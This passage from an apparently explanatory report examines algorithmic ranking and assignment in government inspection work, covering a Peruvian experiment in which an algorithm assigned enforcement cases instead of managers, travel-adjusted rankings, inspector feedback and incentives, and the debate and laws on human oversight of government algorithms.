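Measuring the effect of one inspector's overrides would take many visits, because Boston's results varied by at least six weighted violations around their averages. To measure the effect to within two violations per visit, the city would need at least 70 overrides and 70 checks of places the inspector had skipped, which would take more than a year at the trial's pace. A city could get an answer sooner by grading types of reason, such as "new owner" or "long drive", across all inspectors instead of grading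 each inspector.

### Replacing managers' choices in Peru

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment with OEFA, Peru's national environmental enforcement agency, to test what happens when an agency takes an allocation decision away from people altogether. The decision was which legal analyst should handle each case against a firm. This is desk work that follows an inspection, so the experiment did not involve choosing where to inspect.

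After notifying a firm of the charges, OEFA had nine months to finish the case, or twelve with an extension. If it missed the deadline, it had to drop the case. Managers normally assigned cases as they saw fit. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog, hired dozens of temporary analysts, and built an algorithm to assign cases.

The algorithm shuffled the cases 100 times, each time assigning them evenly among the analysts in each industry and putting those with the nearest deadlines first. For each assignment, a program selected the most valuable set of cases that each analyst had time to complete (known as a knapsack problem). The agency used the assignment that would finish the most cases by the end of the year, according to the program's schedule.

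The researchers randomly divided the analysts into two groups. In the final sample, 56 analysts received 833 cases from the algorithm, and 39 received 572 cases from their managers. To keep the two sets of cases comparable, the researchers first had the algorithm make lists for everyone, then erased the second group's lists and asked managers to share out the same cases.

The experiment also tested a milder tool, suggested completion dates, on a random selection of cases. The dates appeared on 35% of the managers' cases, all the cases of 34 analysts in the algorithm group, and half the cases of the other 22.

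By 31 December 2023, analysts had completed 44% of the cases that managers assigned and 38% of those the algorithm assigned. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The adjusted estimates allow for differences in the cases and the analysts.

| | Comparing within industries only | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of manager | −4.3 (4.5) | −5.0 (2.6) |
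| Case showed a suggested date | +3.9 (3.2) | +4.4 (2.4) |

The researchers had predicted that the algorithm would raise timely completion. The evidence that it lowered it is only moderately strong. The adjusted effects are significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%, and neither is significant without the adjustments. When the researchers simulated 1,000 random reassignments of the analysts between the groups, about 7% produced an effect of the algorithm at least as large as the one observed.

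Ferreira and Cermeño León suggest that managers did better because they matched cases to people. Under managers, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case. Under the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. The fall in timely completion also came almost entirely from complex cases.

This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The greater harm to complex cases was significant only at the 10% level, and it lost significance in a slightly different analysis. Once the researchers controlled for other differences, experienced analysts completed no more cases on time than others. The more even workloads under the algorithm do not seem to have mattered, since the algorithm's effect was similar in teams with equal and unequal loads.

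Suggested dates seemed to help mainly when managers had assigned the cases. Analysts were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish one of these cases on time if it had a date. Among the algorithm's cases, the difference was less than 1 point, but the experiment was too small to show that the two effects really differed. Part of the difference may have come from analysts moving dated cases ahead of undated ones rather than getting more done. Neither tool had a clear effect on fines or on how often firms appealed.

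The design may have made the managers look better than they normally would, because they had fewer analysts than usual to consider and could have matched their cases more carefully. The agency also cancelled nine lists before handing them out, seven of them in the managers' group, though the remaining groups looked similar. The experiment took place during a rush with many new staff, when knowing who could do what may have been especially valuable.

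The experiment gives inspection agencies a reason to use a ranking to choose which places to inspect and have a manager decide which inspector goes to each. It did not test letting managers change an algorithm's assignments, which might have kept some of the benefits of both the algorithm and the managers.

### Putting travel and inspectors' knowledge into the ranking

Peru's managers appear to have taken analysts' experience into account, which the agency already recorded for existing staff. The algorithm did not use this information, and it produced its lists before the agency had hired 34 of the analysts. An agency can reduce the need for overrides by including such information in the ranking.

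Travel is the easiest addition, and the one Boston's inspectors asked for. Instead of sorting restaurants by predicted violations, a city could sort them by

**predicted violations ÷ (travel time + inspection time).**

Suppose an inspection takes an hour. A restaurant with 14 predicted violations that is an hour away yields 7 per hour of travel and inspection. One with 10 predicted violations that is 15 minutes away yields 8, so it should come first. A full route planner would also group nearby visits. The city would find somewhat fewer violations per visit but could make more visits, and inspectors could no longer use distance as a general reason to ignore the list.

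Before the agency produces the ranking, inspectors could also report what they know about a restaurant, such as a closure, a new owner or building work. The agency could then check whether these reports improve its predictions. But an inspector who wants to avoid a restaurant could report something that lowers its risk score. In Dakar, for example, property officials still influenced an algorithm's valuations through the details they entered.

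Adding an inspector's overall opinion may help less than adding facts. In Boston, restaurants that both algorithms had ranked highly were only slightly dirtier if the inspectors had ranked them highly too. The difference could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the inspectors' lists added much to the algorithms' predictions.

### Feedback and incentives

Hoffman and colleagues also suggest giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out, or tying their pay more closely to results. These measures leave the choice with the official but are meant to improve her information or bring her interests closer to the organisation's.

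An inspection department could easily give its inspectors feedback. Each Boston inspector visited too few of the algorithms' chosen restaurants to notice a pattern, but the city could have pooled the results and told all the inspectors how much dirtier those restaurants were. Because of algorithm aversion, average results are probably better feedback than a list of hits and misses.

Feedback will do little if inspectors already believe the ranking and have another reason to ignore it. Swiss employment caseworkers accepted an algorithm's predictions but still gave more attention to people who needed less help. In such cases an agency has to change what it rewards.

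Incentives are risky because inspectors write the records used to measure their success. Paying inspectors for each violation gives them a reason to cite trivial faults, and paying them to follow the ranking gives them a reason to visit restaurants they know are clean. A department could discourage trivial citations by having a second inspector recheck some visits. It could also remove existing disincentives to finding violations, for instance by giving inspectors extra time for the reinspections that violations require.

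### Whether human oversight corrects an algorithm's mistakes

These arrangements are mostly meant to get more out of a ranking without losing what inspectors know. Many governments instead require a person to oversee the algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight, including 23 laws or proposed laws.

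Green objects that these policies depend on people to spot and correct an algorithm's errors, which most research suggests they cannot do reliably. The policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe to use. They also let agencies and software vendors blame a front-line official for a mistake that began with the algorithm.

Green wants agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to show evidence that any human oversight they plan will work. An agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the explanation. Some algorithms would fail this test, and an agency could not then justify using them by adding a human reviewer.

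Xu's model partly supports this argument because, in the model, requiring a person to make every decision can produce worse results than having no person involved. But staff can sometimes catch errors when they have other information to check the algorithm against, as Allegheny County's child-protection workers did when their software displayed wrong scores.

Green is mainly concerned with decisions that directly affect individuals, such as bail and welfare. A mistaken inspection takes up some of a restaurant's time, but the inspector still sees the kitchen before citing anyone. Wrongly skipping a restaurant is harder to correct, because the mistake may go unnoticed. An agency can reduce this risk by inspecting some low-ranked restaurants at random.

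There are still good reasons to keep a person in charge. An algorithm trained on ordinary months may be useless after a flood or during an outbreak. Officials can respond to circumstances that no rule covers, and the public can ask them to explain a choice. Letting inspectors plan their own work may keep them from leaving, and it may also encourage them to stay informed, as in the model by Athey and colleagues.

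Some of these reasons can be met without letting inspectors choose freely from a long list. A manager can suspend the ranking in an emergency and take responsibility for the schedule, and inspectors can be allowed to refuse a pointless visit. Morale and the incentive to gather information are stronger arguments for letting inspectors choose some visits themselves.

### What the law requires

Glaeser and colleagues found that all 55 inspection departments they interviewed gave inspectors considerable authority, but the laws Green describes do not clearly require this. Green wrote in 2022, so an agency would need to check the rules that now apply to it.

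| Rule, as Green describes it | Whether it would cover a ranking of places to inspect |
|---|---|
| The EU's data-protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Doubtful, especially if a person approves the schedule and an inspector decides on any penalty |
| Canada requires human intervention, and a human final decision, when federal agencies use high-risk AI | Only for federal agencies, and only if the ranking counts as high-risk |
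| Washington State requires meaningful human review of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition | No, unless the ranking uses facial recognition |

The European Commission also called human oversight "strictly necessary" in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which has since become law. Whether the Act's oversight duties apply to inspection rankings depends on how the Act classifies them.

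Even where a rule requires human review, it may not settle who chooses the next visit. A manager who approves the week's schedule, as Chicago's food-protection director did, could satisfy the rule without giving each inspector the power to override the schedule.
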